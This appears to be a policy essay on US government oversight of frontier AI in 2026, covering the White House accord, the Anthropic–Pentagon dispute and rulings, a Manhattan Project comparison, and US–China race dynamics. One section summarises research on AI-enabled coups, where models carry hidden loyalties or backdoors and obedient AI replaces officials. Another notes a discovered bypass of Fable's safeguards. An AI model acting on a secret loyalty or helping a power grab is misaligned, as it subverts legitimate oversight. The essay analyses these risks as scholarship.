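By September, the leading developers were asking for more direction than the government wanted to give. On September 29, the White House answered Amodei's appeal with the Accord on Super Intelligence.

The accord asks companies that train frontier models to set up four layers of control, which Mascellino describes:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from hacking other systems.
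2. A separate internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. The pact covers all five American frontier developers. It is broader than the June order because it applies during training and includes alignment as well as biological and chemical threats.

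But the accord has no penalties. The auditors report to a committee of the company's own board, and nothing in the four layers limits how fast a developer may advance. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

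The signatories left room for future laws and disagreed with the White House about how much the accord had settled. Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks declared that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). On October 4 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vance and Bessent among its members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The three are powerful but are not specialists in testing AI models.

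| Action | Could a developer refuse? | What the government published |
|---|---|---|
| Testing order, June 2 | Yes | The full order |
| Controls on Fable and Mythos, June 12 | No, on pain of criminal and civil penalties | No detailed reasons at the time |
| Request to delay GPT-5.6, June | Formally yes | A denial that OpenAI needed permission |
| Testing framework, August 4 | Yes | Nothing |
| White House accord, September 29 | Yes | The full accord |

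Officials used their strongest power when nobody at a frontier developer had asked them to, and later declined to create a lasting power that several developers had requested. A report from Amazon prompted more action in a day than Amodei's appeal did in a month. This suggests that the administration would act against what it saw as an immediate security threat, but not to slow the whole industry.

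### Congress before and after the midterm elections

Congress had several AI bills to choose from in September. Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, wanted an AI kill switch, Senator Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence, and Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed their leaders for a vote on a safety bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). None of the bills had a timetable, according to *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026).

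Kennedy tried and failed to pass his AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent in mid-September (The Express Tribune, 2026, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*). By the day of the White House accord, bipartisan talks on a safety bill had stalled too (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). That week, a Republican objection blocked Senator Mark Warner's bill to require government review of frontier models. Warner promised to keep trying (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

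A single senator can block a request for unanimous consent, so these defeats do not show that most senators opposed the bills. Senate leaders had not set aside time for a normal debate and vote. As of early December, federal law still does not require developers to submit frontier models for review.

The Democratic majorities that take office in January could change this, though probably not quickly. Bills that have not passed will lapse with the old Congress and have to be reintroduced. Democrats generally favour stricter rules, but Touchberry found both parties divided (*Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation*, 2026). Most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house.

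The new majorities will have more immediate power over oversight and spending. Committee chairs could subpoena the unpublished August framework and the tests behind the Fable decision. Congress could also fund CAISI through a large spending bill, which a president is less likely to veto than a separate AI bill.

### Technical capacity

CAISI needs that money. It began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, and for 2024 Congress allowed it up to $10 million. If each employee costs $250,000 a year in pay and overheads, that is enough for 40 people and no computing power. Britain launched its own institute, now the AI Security Institute, with £100 million. By 2025 it had a budget of about £66 million a year (roughly $85 million) and more than 100 technical staff. The American economy is about eight times as large as Britain's, so Britain was spending more than 60 times as much relative to the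 size of its economy.

These figures predate Mythos, and CAISI can also get help from the NSA and other agencies. Still, they show how little the United States had invested in civilian testing before it needed that testing. In July Kessler's bureau was asking Congress to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million. The increase is about 18 times what Congress allowed for the US institute in 2024, although the bureau polices exports of every kind.

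The two institutes are more alike in their access to models. Both rely on agreements with developers, and neither can compel a company to hand over a model or stop a release. CAISI's early agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic gave it access to major new models before and after release, but the Congressional Research Service notes that they did not cover every frontier developer or require public reporting. A larger budget would therefore improve CAISI's testing but not give it more authority.

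It might not have prevented the June crisis either. Anthropic says that the US government, the British institute, private organisations and its own staff together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before launch. Amazon found its technique within two days of the release. Even many testers can't find every narrow flaw in advance.

A stronger CAISI would have helped more after the discovery, when officials needed to know how serious the flaw was. The export controls lasted 18 days, and one source told Axios that far more agencies were involved than a single technical problem should need. A well-staffed agency with a clear mandate could have compared Fable with other models over a weekend, giving officials an answer before they decided whether to keep the models offline.

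### Unfit officials or missing law

Someone who thinks these officials are unfit to direct frontier AI can cite a good deal of evidence. They demanded a fix in 90 minutes, gave few reasons, and let an existing quarrel with Anthropic influence the dispute. They also contradicted their own policies by requiring a licence ten days after disclaiming licensing, while the administration was running a programme to promote American AI abroad, as Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) pointed out.

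Ball, who once advised this administration on AI, puts more of the blame on the lack of a law. He thinks Anthropic and the government both made things worse, and predicts more chaotic decisions until Congress acts. Reddie's analysis of export controls supports him. The controls are meant to stop goods and technical information from crossing borders, but Fable's weights stayed on American servers. Officials worried about a safeguard therefore had to regulate Fable's users by nationality. A statute could have allowed a narrower remedy.

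The two cases in June also favour Ball's explanation, up to a point. The same officials, still without legal authority, did much better with GPT-5.6 once they had time and let CAISI test the model first. This suggests the government's specialists can do useful work when its political leaders wait for their advice, which a law could require those leaders to do except in an emergency.

But the absence of law was partly the administration's choice. It wrote the disclaimer in section 3(c), kept its August framework secret and answered a request for binding limits with a non-binding pact. Kessler told the House that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". Officials also did not need a statute to explain themselves to Anthropic or to treat its competitors the same way. If Commerce skipped a legal process in June, as the House members suspected, a new law would help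 only if courts were ready to enforce it.

The lack of legislation explains the government's crude methods better than it explains its secrecy and favouritism. Developers therefore have good reason to ask for a narrow statute of the kind Amodei and Ball want, but much less reason to offer the present administration broad discretion. While Congress debates, developers could also ask the White House to publish the August framework, which would require no vote and would let their smaller competitors see the rules.

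## Whether a directing government would pursue safety or its own ends

How much discretion a government should have over frontier AI depends partly on how it would use that discretion. The clearest evidence comes from early 2026, when the US Department of War tried to remove two limits that Anthropic had placed on military use of Claude.

### Two limits in a contract

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic gave the defence department a looser usage policy than it gave ordinary customers, and by January 2026 that policy allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. But the policy had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system picks a target and attacks it without a human decision. The department did not treat these limits as a danger at first. Judge Rita Lin of the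 U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that the department gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance, after 18 months of vetting, while both limits were in force.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Department of War discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's own AI platform. The department wanted Anthropic to replace every restriction with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". In January Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put similar wording into all the department's AI contracts. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous attacks and surveillance. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous attacks reliably, and that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written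 to address. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said no supplier would hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits. Amodei refused publicly on February 26.

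### The threat to compel

The Defense Production Act mainly lets the president put government orders ahead of a company's other orders. President Biden also used it to require AI developers to report their safety tests. According to The Cairo Review, exceptional government access to frontier models became normal with that requirement.

Forcing a company to give up its terms of use would have gone much further than collecting reports. The department could have argued that it was ordering the same product as before under different conditions. But the regulations for priority orders let a supplier reject an order if the customer will not meet its regular terms of sale, and Anthropic could have relied on that rule to defend its usage policy. A supplier can also reject an order for an item it does not supply. That rule would have applied as well if the department had wanted a version of Claude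 retrained to stop refusing certain tasks, since Anthropic did not make such a model. Judges might still have deferred to the government during a military conflict. Hegseth never invoked the act, so no court has decided the question.

### The designation

On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving departments that relied on it six months to do so. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, his announcement would have stopped an aircraft maker that supplies the military from using Claude to answer customers' emails. Venable's *Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* (2026) reports Anthropic's statement that the government had never before publicly applied the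 supply chain risk label to an American company.

The formal letters reached Anthropic on March 4. That morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated for the department, emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here". Two days earlier, Michael had signed the memo that described Anthropic as an unacceptable threat to national security. He probably did not fear sabotage from a company he was still trying to hire. He may have meant the designation to pressure Anthropic in the negotiations.

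### Who should decide lawful military use

The government's case starts from democratic accountability. Voters choose the president and Congress, who answer for how the armed forces fight, but nobody elected Amodei. On this view, a supplier that forbids a lawful use of AI is overruling the people's representatives on a matter of life and death. Anthropic partly agreed, since Amodei wrote that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions.

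Commanders also need to know that a system will work. By Michael's account, Anthropic's leaders said in December that the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. An Anthropic executive later asked another contractor about Claude's part in a military operation. Amodei told the department that the company had no objection, but officials could reasonably ask whether it would object next time. Joel Thayer, a senior fellow at the America First Policy Institute who filed a brief supporting the department, stresses this uncertainty in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026). The uncertainty would grow with every supplier that set its own limits. A company could refuse to let the military use its model to defend a particular ally, and officers would have to check a dozen contracts before acting.

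Finally, the department asked only for lawful uses. Existing law on surveillance and the conduct of war would still have applied to anything it did with Claude.

Anthropic's case starts from the freedom to decline a sale. The department had other suppliers, so a refusal by Anthropic blocked only the use of Claude. The company also knew better than its customer where the model was likely to fail, and a manufacturer can tell an air force not to fly a plane above a certain speed without taking command of the air force.

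Its other argument is that a promise to act lawfully constrains a government less than it seems to when the government interprets the law itself. The National Security Agency collected records of Americans' phone calls in bulk for years, from 2006 with the approval of a court that sat in secret. In 2015 a federal appeals court held that the statute cited for the programme had never authorised it. American agencies also buy location data and other personal information from brokers without a warrant. A model could combine far more of this data than a person could search, and build a profile of almost everyone. The Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" but does not ban the weapons, and the department can rewrite it.

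The government is right that a company should not be the final authority on how a democracy defends itself. That supports ending the contract, which Anthropic accepted, but it does not support punishing the company for refusing, much less show that the law on surveillance is adequate. If officials had no plans for either prohibited use, the limits would have caused them little trouble beyond some uncertainty about borderline cases.

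Anthropic's limits also had an obvious weakness, since they did not bind its competitors. On the day the deadline expired, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply the Pentagon. Amodei told his staff that the protections in it were "safety theater". Whether or not he was right, only a rule that binds the government can prevent a use that one developer refuses but another will permit.

### What the courts have decided

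Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two statutes. In California, Judge Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures in March (*Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*) and on August 27 gave final judgment for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. In Washington, the appeals court refused in April to suspend the other designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed "financial harm to a single private company" against judicial control of military supply during a war. The court upheld the designation on September 25 by two votes to one (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, D.C. Circuit, 2026).

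| Issue | District court in California, August | D.C. Circuit, September |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | A 2010 provision on defence systems | A 2018 act on federal supply chains |
| Who can pose a supply chain risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Did Anthropic meet the definition? | No | Yes |
| Why did the government act? | To punish criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Was the procedure fair? | No, Anthropic had no hearing beforehand | Yes, Anthropic could respond afterwards |

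The different definitions explain part of the split. A law about adversaries is a poor fit for an American company with a security clearance, while a law about any person can cover one. Even so, the 2018 act concerns sabotage, malicious functions and other manipulation of a product. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the act did not authorise the exclusion. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary at key points when Congress had described the threats it meant.

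The judges also disagreed about the risk. Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot see, change or shut down a model once the department has installed it, and that the department tests every new version before approving it. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority in Washington that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude’s design" (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). He noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had already stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users. In the one such case that Lin discusses, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. The two findings are compatible, because a company that cannot alter an installed model can still train the next one differently, which is a reason to test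 the next one or not to buy it.

Katsas relied on timing to assess the department's motive. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without suffering for it, and the department acted only when the negotiations failed. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces this part of the opinion. The timing is a good explanation of why the department stopped buying Claude, but it does not explain why the housing finance regulator had to stop too, or why military contractors should have ended unrelated business with Anthropic. Lin reviewed those broader measures, and in a memo Michael had counted the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as part of the risk.

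Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on October 13, arguing that the ruling leaves companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). A bipartisan group of 17 former officials supported the request and warned that the decision would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider*). The request was still pending in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

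In September, before the courts had finished, the department was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Claude by October, as Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. Other parts of the government kept working with Anthropic, and the National Security Agency began using the company's Mythos model in the spring.

The same administration demanded stronger safeguards from Anthropic in June, when it forced Fable and Mythos offline. Officials wanted more protection against foreign attackers and fewer restrictions on themselves. A developer can therefore expect a government to take some dangers seriously, but it should not expect officials to limit their own use of AI voluntarily.

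### Physicists who asked for state direction

Nuclear physicists faced a similar choice in 1939. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, realised that uranium might sustain a chain reaction and make a new kind of bomb possible. He first asked other physicists to keep their results secret. Enrico Fermi reluctantly agreed, but voluntary restraint failed because Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published anyway.

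Szilard and Albert Einstein then wrote a letter to President Roosevelt, dated August 2, 1939, warning that Germany might build such a bomb. They asked for permanent contact between the government and the physicists, a supply of uranium ore and help in finding money for experiments, but did not ask the government to take over the research. Roosevelt received the letter in October and appointed a committee, which provided $6,000.

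The work became urgent only after British scientists concluded in 1941 that a bomb was feasible. The US Army took charge in 1942, and the Manhattan Project eventually cost about $2 billion and employed about 125,000 people at its peak, more money and labor than any university could have provided. In return, the Army decided who could work on the project, what each person could know and whom they could talk to. Einstein never received a clearance. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, drafted an order to intern Szilard as an enemy alien, but the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, would not sign it.

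Many of the scientists on the Manhattan Project had joined because they feared a German bomb. By the end of 1944, Allied intelligence had evidence that Germany was nowhere near building one. Joseph Rotblat left the project, but almost everyone else stayed. After Germany surrendered in May 1945, the US government prepared to use the bomb against Japan.

In June 1945 a committee of Chicago scientists under James Franck urged the government to demonstrate the atomic bomb in an uninhabited place before representatives of other countries. The Franck Report warned that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy trust and start a nuclear arms race. Four senior physicists who advised the government, including Fermi and Robert Oppenheimer, replied that they could not suggest a demonstration likely to end the war. They added that scientists had "no claim to special competence" in political and military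 problems, an argument much like the one Hegseth's department made to Anthropic in 2026.

In July, Szilard and 69 colleagues signed a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had learned the detailed terms of surrender and rejected them. The petition had to pass through the Army, and Truman probably never saw it.

The scientists had more success after the war. The War Department backed a bill that would have given military officers a large role in atomic research and imposed severe secrecy. Physicists formed associations, spoke to newspapers and lobbied Congress against it. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 instead created a commission of five civilians, but it also gave the government a monopoly on nuclear material and made information about atomic weapons secret from the moment it was created.

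Civilian control of atomic energy did not let the scientists decide weapons policy. Oppenheimer chaired the Atomic Energy Commission's main advisory committee, which in 1949 advised against a rush to build the hydrogen bomb. Three months later, Truman ordered work on it to go ahead. In 1954 the commission revoked Oppenheimer's security clearance, partly because he had opposed the bomb.

The comparison with AI companies fails in important ways. Szilard asked the government to speed up work on a weapon, while Amodei has asked it to slow down a technology with many peaceful uses. The physicists owned no laboratory and could not legally tell the public what they knew. Anthropic could publish its refusal, sue the government and keep earning money from other customers. That gives a company more power to resist officials than the physicists had, but it also gives the public more reason to ask whether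 the company is resisting out of principle or to protect its business.

The atomic bomb project shows that a government need not keep to the purpose for which it was invited in. Germany's defeat removed the physicists' reason for building the bomb, but the government still had its own. The physicists' private advice on using the bomb had little effect, though their public campaign helped change a law. A developer that asks for direction would do well to have the terms set in statute before it hands anything over.

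### Power without other people's cooperation

Advanced AI could make misuse of state power harder to resist than it was in 1945. Even dictators have needed soldiers, officials and engineers to carry out their orders. In August 1991 hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow, but an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI systems able to replace the people who carry out orders would remove this protection.

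Replacing officials with obedient AI systems makes an unlawful order more likely to be carried out. Suppose the order needs ten officials, each with an 80% chance of obeying. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten obey is about 11%. If AI systems replace eight of them, it rises to 64%. In practice, officials don't decide independently, because one refusal often encourages others, and replacing most of them would weaken that effect too.

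*AI-Enabled Coups* describes three ways AI could make it easier to seize power. Leaders could deploy systems that are openly loyal to them instead of to the law. Someone could build a secret loyalty into a model, which might then spread through the government and the armed forces without anyone noticing the loyalty. Or a small group could keep the most capable systems for itself and use them to plan, persuade or hack on a scale nobody else could match.

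Company heads could do all of this too, and the second and third ways might be easier for them than for a president, because they control training and see new models first. For now, they depend on their staff. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Those employees supported their chief executive, but they could equally have turned against him. Staff will have less influence once AI does most of the research, and fewer people will be inside the company to notice a hidden loyalty and report it.

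Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose safeguards for both kinds of leader.

| Danger | For company heads | For rulers |
|---|---|---|
| Open loyalty to a leader | Models refuse to help with a coup, whoever asks | Government AI obeys the law and serves no party; nobody commands enough military AI for a coup |
| Secret loyalty | Outside audits and strict security around training | Several suppliers for military systems |
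| Exclusive access | Disclosure of capabilities, and access for several independent groups | Technical staff for the legislature; no single national project unless other risks require one |

In the Pentagon dispute, Michael feared that a private model might contain hidden biases or backdoors, which is a fear of secret loyalty. The fear was sensible even though he had no evidence against Anthropic, and audits and a second supplier would address it. But the D.C. Circuit accepted a supplier's built-in restrictions as part of the evidence that the supplier was a risk. A model built to refuse to help with a coup has such a restriction, so under the September ruling its developer has to worry that officials will call the restriction sabotage.

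The developers' own constitutions offer little protection against the developers. Anthropic trains Claude on a constitution that tells it to resist illegitimate concentrations of power, even by Anthropic. But Anthropic writes, interprets and enforces the document, and could rewrite it at any time. Free Systems' *The Enlightened Absolutists* (2026) compares this arrangement to the rule of Frederick the Great, the tolerant Prussian king whose reforms depended on his own goodwill. The essay recommends an outside board of five to seven people with access to internal deliberations and the power to delay any deployment by 90 days. Employees could also trigger a delay by petition. A company that feared losing ground could promise to accept such a board as soon as its competitors did.

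The risk depends on how reliable AI becomes and how far one group gets ahead. If competitors and open models are only months behind, exclusive access does not last long. That is less reassuring when the group ahead is a government, because opponents who download an equally good model still lack its army and drones.

### Which powers are easiest to misuse

A public project that absorbed all the frontier developers would be the most dangerous form of direction in this respect. In February a private company refused the government and told the public why, and in March it went to court. In a single state laboratory, the same disagreement would have stayed in an internal memo, and its author would have had about as little influence as Franck. Majority state ownership carries a similar danger if the state can replace directors who object.

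Powers to compel are the next most open to misuse, especially the power to make a developer supply a model or remove a safeguard. Open-ended powers to punish, including blacklisting and export controls without published criteria, are nearly as risky. The Stimson Center observed after the Fable episode that governments can use model reviews and export controls to discipline uncooperative companies as well as for safety. A power to block a model on a few listed grounds is safer because officials cannot use it directly to order a new weapon. Reporting and testing are the least open to misuse, as long as the agency that learns a model's secrets cannot freely exploit them.

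Congress could reduce these dangers most directly by limiting what the government may do with AI. It could require a warrant before agencies use AI to assemble profiles from purchased data, and a human decision before a weapon kills. Elected representatives would then be setting the limits, which would answer the government's best argument, and the rules would apply whichever company supplied the model. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported some progress on weapons rules by July. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* recommends strong limits in the defence bill for 2027. A Senate panel has also proposed an oversight board for the Pentagon's stakes in companies and regular briefings on them (Williams, 2026, *NDAA provisions would reshape Pentagon’s use of ownership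 stakes in private companies*).

A law could also separate the government's roles as customer and regulator. The department that wants to use a model should not decide whether the model's developer may stay in business, and an agency that tests models for safety should not be able to demand better terms for the military.

Duties to give written reasons are worth more than they may seem, but they protect a company only if courts examine the reasons quickly and critically. Both supply chain statutes require a written finding that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. Lin could therefore see that the department's whole justification was a four-page memo, written after the president and Hegseth had announced their decisions, and that the memo did not show which milder measures anyone had considered. But Anthropic waited six months for her final judgment, and the judges in Washington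 accepted a similar finding.

If the September ruling stands, Congress would have to amend the 2018 act to restore much of that protection. The amendment could require evidence of intended sabotage before an agency excludes an American company, and state that openly declared limits on a product's use are not sabotage. The department could still switch to another supplier, as Amodei had offered to help it do.

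## Whether one government's direction would slow the race or sharpen it

An American law would bind Anthropic and OpenAI but not a developer in Beijing or Hangzhou. If Chinese developers kept racing while American ones slowed, the Americans might lose their lead and the world might still get a dangerous system. Opponents of government direction often rely on this point. Supporters reply that only governments can persuade each other to slow down.

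### A rival outside the law

In the two-developer game described earlier, a law that makes both developers pace raises each one's payoff from 2 to 3. Suppose a foreign rival keeps racing because the law cannot reach it, and this lowers each paced developer's payoff by *d* (not the discount in the repeated game). Each developer then gets 3 − *d*, which is still better than the 2 they would get by racing at home as long as *d* is below 1. For example, each gets 2.6 if *d* is 0.4, but only 1.5 if *d* is 1.5.

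Only the extra loss from slowing down counts towards *d*, so *d* excludes damage by a rival that would have caught up without the law.

The law may also change what the rival does. If there is a chance *q* that the rival slows down too, the expected loss falls to (1 − *q*)*d*. With *d* at 1.5, the law is worthwhile if *q* is above 1/3. But if the government's involvement alarmed the rival into racing harder, *d* would rise.

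If a developer produced two much stronger models a year and each was delayed for the full 60 to 90 days Amodei proposed, it would lose four to six months a year to a rival that never waited. At that rate, a seven-month lead would last 14 to 21 months. The real loss would be smaller, because other work would continue during the wait and a rival that learns by copying the leader would slow down too.

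### How far behind the rivals are

The research group Epoch AI calculated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of 7 months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. That roughly matches Amodei's and the Stimson Center's figures, though judging by Kimi K3, the gap can sometimes be smaller.

Comparisons of released models can be misleading, because an American developer may use a much better model internally for months. Chinese developers may have unreleased models too. Open weights create a separate problem for any government, since nobody can recall a model that people around the world have downloaded.

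Developers behind the leaders benefit as models take less computing power to train and less money to use. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given standard had halved about every eight months since 2012. At that rate, a developer with a quarter of the chips it needs today could train an equally capable model 16 months from now without buying more. The estimate is uncertain, and the wait could plausibly be from 10 to 28 months. The price of using a model has fallen even faster. Stanford's AI Index found that the price of GPT-3.5's level of performance fell more than 280-fold between late 2022 and late 2024.

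Given these figures, a short delay is much easier to defend than a long one. A two-month delay would use up part of the American lead, while a two-year delay might let rivals reach the same capability with the chips they already have.

### Chip controls

Export controls on chips are meant to keep rivals from catching up. The United States has required licences for sales of certain advanced chips to China since 2022. In December 2025 President Trump loosened the policy by letting Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the proceeds going to the US government, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026).

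The H200 was still the best chip China could buy under licence in November 2026. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent saw few Chinese orders for it as China tried to develop its own chips. He thought China was "probably many years behind".

Chinese companies can get around the controls by renting American chips in other countries' data centres, and US officials suspect that some buyers smuggle chips into China. On November 16 the Commerce Department issued a rule requiring overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies to identify their end users. It also added licensing requirements for chip sales to five countries with a high risk of diversion, including Malaysia and Singapore, as Tang (2026) reported in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American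 AI*.

If Chinese chips are years behind but Chinese models are only months behind, Chinese developers must be making up the difference, perhaps by using their chips more efficiently, copying American models, or renting and smuggling better hardware. The controls may still have worked, since the gap in models might have been smaller without them. A chip shortage could also hurt more in future, because a developer that automates its research will need computing power to run thousands of AI researchers as well as to train models.

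Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the controls a failure in May 2025 and argued that they had encouraged Chinese competitors. Huang and Amodei disagreed about China throughout 2026, as Parekh observes. But Huang was more careful when he testified to the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, weeks after he had resigned over his ties to a Chinese executive and then returned to his job. *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) maintains that America is best served when the world builds its AI infrastructure on American technology. Huang also said that America should always get the most advanced chips first, and he did not ask Congress to lift the controls.

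*Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records Senator Elizabeth Warren accusing Huang of putting Nvidia's profits from chip sales ahead of national security. Still, his argument has some force, because Washington can cut off a country that depends on American chips but loses that power once the country makes good chips of its own. However, chips sold today can soon train dangerous models, and anyone who expects the most dangerous systems within a few years should give that risk more weight.

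### How a state project could provoke a rival

Advocates of an American superintelligence project usually assume that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and work out how China would respond:

1. China would see the project as a threat to its survival, because superintelligence might disable its nuclear deterrent.
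2. It would probably find out about the project, since a government cannot easily hide huge data centres, their electricity use and the movements of researchers.
3. It could try to keep pace by stealing the results, as the Soviet Union did with the Manhattan Project.
4. If American security prevented theft, China would have more reason to attack before the project succeeded, perhaps with cyberattacks or a limited strike on data centres.

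On this account, the project could avoid a serious risk of war only if China did not understand the stakes, never discovered how far the project had got, or thought it could win the race itself. If China did not understand the stakes, there would be no reason to race. It is unlikely to remain unaware of the project's progress, and it would think it could win only if the race were so close that neither side had time for safety. Moving the work to a few guarded sites would improve security but would not solve the problem, because having fewer targets to hit would make the project easier to attack.

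Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang also expect a state's bid for dominance to provoke sabotage, but in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) they argue that the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A government that saw a rival making such a bid could start with espionage and covert interference with training, then move to open cyberattacks on power and cooling systems, and finally bomb the data centres. If every government expected this response, none would gain by bidding for dominance.

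Barnett and Scher doubt that such a standoff would be stable. Each project's security would have to be strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing the model but weak enough for rival governments to monitor the work and sabotage it. The security that advocates of a public project want would therefore undermine MAIM. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high both under mutual threats of sabotage and under a US national project. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that an AI race would also make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to become a war.

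These arguments depend heavily on superintelligence arriving suddenly. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that if AI improved gradually, other countries could probably keep up and nobody would gain a decisive advantage. China would then have less reason to attack, and the United States would have less reason to race.

If China believed that Anthropic was about to build a system that could defeat the Chinese army, Anthropic's private ownership would not reassure it. But a state project would add secrecy, pooled computing power and often an openly military purpose, while a regulator with the power to delay training would add none of these. The risk of provoking China is therefore a strong argument against a national race to superintelligence but a weak one against the law Amodei wants.

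### What only governments can do

Katzke and Futerman describe the race as a trust dilemma, in which each country prefers mutual restraint but will race if it expects the other to. In their example, both countries get 10 if they hold back and 1 if they race. A country that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets 0. (Their published table has these last two numbers the wrong way round, but the text makes the intended order clear.)

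Suppose one government believes the other will hold back with probability *p*. Holding back is worth 10*p*, while racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, so holding back is better if *p* is above about 11%. If mutual restraint were worth only 3, *p* would have to be above 50%. Governments that consider the race extremely dangerous could thus accept imperfect inspections, while those that see only a moderate danger would need much better proof. If a government thought winning alone was better than mutual restraint, it would be in a prisoner's dilemma and would do better to race even if it trusted the other to hold back.

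A company can do little to create this trust because, unlike a government, it has no spy satellites and cannot demand entry to a foreign data centre or offer China lower tariffs in return for inspections. Katzke and Futerman think that satellite images, whistleblowers, outside auditors and monitoring built into chips could together provide enough evidence of a secret superintelligence project.

Inspections can also expose military secrets, a common reason arms control fails. To reduce this risk, Katzke and Futerman suggest keeping frontier training away from the computers that run military AI. They do not think a treaty could cover AI in general, because civilian and military uses are too hard to tell apart. Even a treaty limited to frontier training would become harder to enforce if developers could spread training across many sites or needed far fewer chips.

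Belfield proposes using access to chips as an incentive. An international agency would check that each country regulated frontier training properly, and only countries that passed could import the most advanced chips. Many steps in chip production involve only one to three companies, so a few governments could control the supply. China's small orders for the H200 raise some doubt that it would accept this bargain, but they don't show what it would give up for better chips.

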